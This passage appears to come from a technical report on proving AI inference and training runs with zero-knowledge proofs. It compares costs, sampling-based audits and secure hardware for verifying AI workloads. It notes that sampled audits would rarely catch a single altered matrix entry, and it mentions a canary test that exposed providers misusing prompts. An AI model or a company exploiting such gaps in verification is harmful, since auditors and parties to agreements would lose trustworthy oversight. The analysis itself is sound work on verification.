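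**Folding and recursion** merge many proofs into one, which mainly helps the verifier. For FlashProve, the merging step would have to prove that each 18.78 MB proof had been checked, and each check involves roughly 300,000 to 600,000 hash steps. Rothblum reports that Flock, a prover specialised in hash functions, can prove 82,100 BLAKE3 steps per second on one processor core. At that speed, proving the hashing in one check would take 4 to 7 seconds, but proving the rest of the check could take much longer. Flock takes about 170 times as long to prove a SHA-256 hash as an ordinary program takes to compute it, and 245 times as long for Keccak. These ratios would be higher if the ordinary program had used the chip's special hashing instructions. If proving the rest of FlashProve's 21-second check took 200 times as long as running it, the proof would take over an hour on one core.

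**Dedicated chips.** A chip could speed up hashing and field arithmetic, but proof systems change quickly. A chip designed in 2023 for elliptic curves would not speed up FlashProve. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, whose proposal for proving training is described below, estimate that trusted verification chips would take six to ten years to develop, including certification. A proving chip would not need certification, because a sound verifier rejects false proofs whatever hardware made them.

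**Software written with AI.** 杨 reports that Claude did most of the work on FlashProve and that Lean makes up 95.2% of the repository, nearly 400 MB. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, used Claude to formalise VEIL's main theorems. Using AI this way could shorten the time between an idea for a faster protocol and a version people can trust. But AI can also speed up ordinary inference software, and every speedup there raises the overhead.

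A further tenfold reduction seems plausible if several of these gains combine. A hundredfold reduction would probably require committing to far fewer intermediate values.

### Could anyone prove a whole training run?

Training is harder to prove than inference because each step also includes a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, and the weight update itself. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could still work for the largest models. They cite two analyses that reached the opposite conclusion. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit wrote that these techniques could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times.

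Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid most of this work by proving only samples of the computation. During training, the company publishes Merkle roots of selected intermediate values, while a separate device records hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks a step and some random entries. The company reruns that part of the step and proves that the chosen entries are correct in the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs used.

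The prover must instead follow every multiplication and addition behind a sampled entry, because sum-check needs exact sums. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume about 90 constraints for each pair of operations and a speed of one million constraints per second per GPU. One GPU could check about 11,000 multiplications per second at that rate, compared with about 1.9 trillion for FlashProve, which uses integers and sum-check. The proposal is still practical because it checks only a small sample of entries.

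For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, proving every entry of one training step would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, or 170 years on 1,024 GPUs. If the proof covers only 4,605 sampled entries for most matrix products, a step takes 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, or about 7 hours on the same GPUs, and costs about $14,000. In a run of 100,000 steps, the auditor would ask for 10 such proofs and about 10,600 smaller ones. These proofs would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Proving every step, even with sampled entries, would cost about $1.4 billion.

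If 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, the sample will almost certainly catch the error, since the chance of missing every wrong entry is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But if a company changes one entry in a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix, the sample has about a 0.014% chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also rely on other checks, such as the recorded network traffic.

Most of the estimates are untested. The number of constraints per operation could be from 50 to 150, and the assumed proving speed may be optimistic. Making the training arithmetic repeatable slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%, but splitting individual layers across GPUs could slow training further. Nobody has yet shown a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the riskiest milestone in their plan. They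 expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they suggest starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed rule can compute the reward.

The two sides mostly estimate the overhead of different things. The figure of 500,000 is an estimate for existing methods of proving training, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only a small, random part of the training. Their argument doesn't show that complete proofs of training are close. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) also considers training harder to verify than inference. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that the tools for verifying an international agreement "aren't ready to deploy today".

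*zkLLMPoT* has the company prove how well its finished model predicts a set of texts, instead of proving the training run. The company commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts. The work doesn't depend on how long training lasted, but the proof can't show which data or how much compute the company used. The prediction score is the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token, so the same kind of proof could be useful for certifying a rollout's total log-probability.

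### The break-even condition

Let P be the worker's spending on proofs, K the trainer's spending on receiving and checking them, and R the price of getting the same assurance by recomputation or secure hardware. Proofs save money overall only if

P + K < R.

At the same rental prices as before, P is about $7,600 and K about $230 for a billion tokens with FlashProve, not counting data transfer. The table assumes that workers decode 1,000 tokens per second per H100, so decoding the billion tokens costs $833.

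| Alternative | R for a billion tokens | How many times cheaper proofs must become |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation at half of peak speed | $29 | 270 |
| Recomputation at the speed of Anthropic's vLLM test | $104 | 75 |
| Secure hardware that makes decoding 20% more expensive | $167 | 47 |
| Recomputation at vLLM's speed, with repeatable decoding that costs 20% more | $271 | 29 |

The last row comes closest to the assurance of a proof, because repeatable arithmetic removes most of the rounding differences that could conceal cheating. A proof that also covered random sampling might have a higher overhead than the one assumed in the table.

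Secure hardware requires trust, which its price doesn't reflect. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI is testing private inference based on such hardware. Miller also describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone would use them. The routing service OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only on secure hardware. A leaked prompt shows that the hardware protects only part of a service, though not that a chip signed a false statement.

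When the alternative is recomputation, better cryptography alone probably can't meet the condition. A prover normally has to run the same prefill as the trainer, so if both pay the same for GPU time, P is at least about as large as R. A worker could skip the prefill by saving the intermediate values while decoding, but a model with 64 layers of width 5,120 produces about 6.5 million of them per token, or at least 6.5 GB for a 1,000-token rollout. Proofs could still break even if the worker's GPU time were much cheaper than the trainer's.

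They could also break even if many parties needed to check the same rollouts. With n independent checkers, the condition becomes P + nK < nR, or

n > P / (R − K),

provided that K is less than R. At today's prices, K is larger than the $104 for recomputation at vLLM's speed, so no number of checkers is enough. If checking fell to $10, proofs would pay off with 81 checkers, and if proving also became ten times cheaper, with nine.
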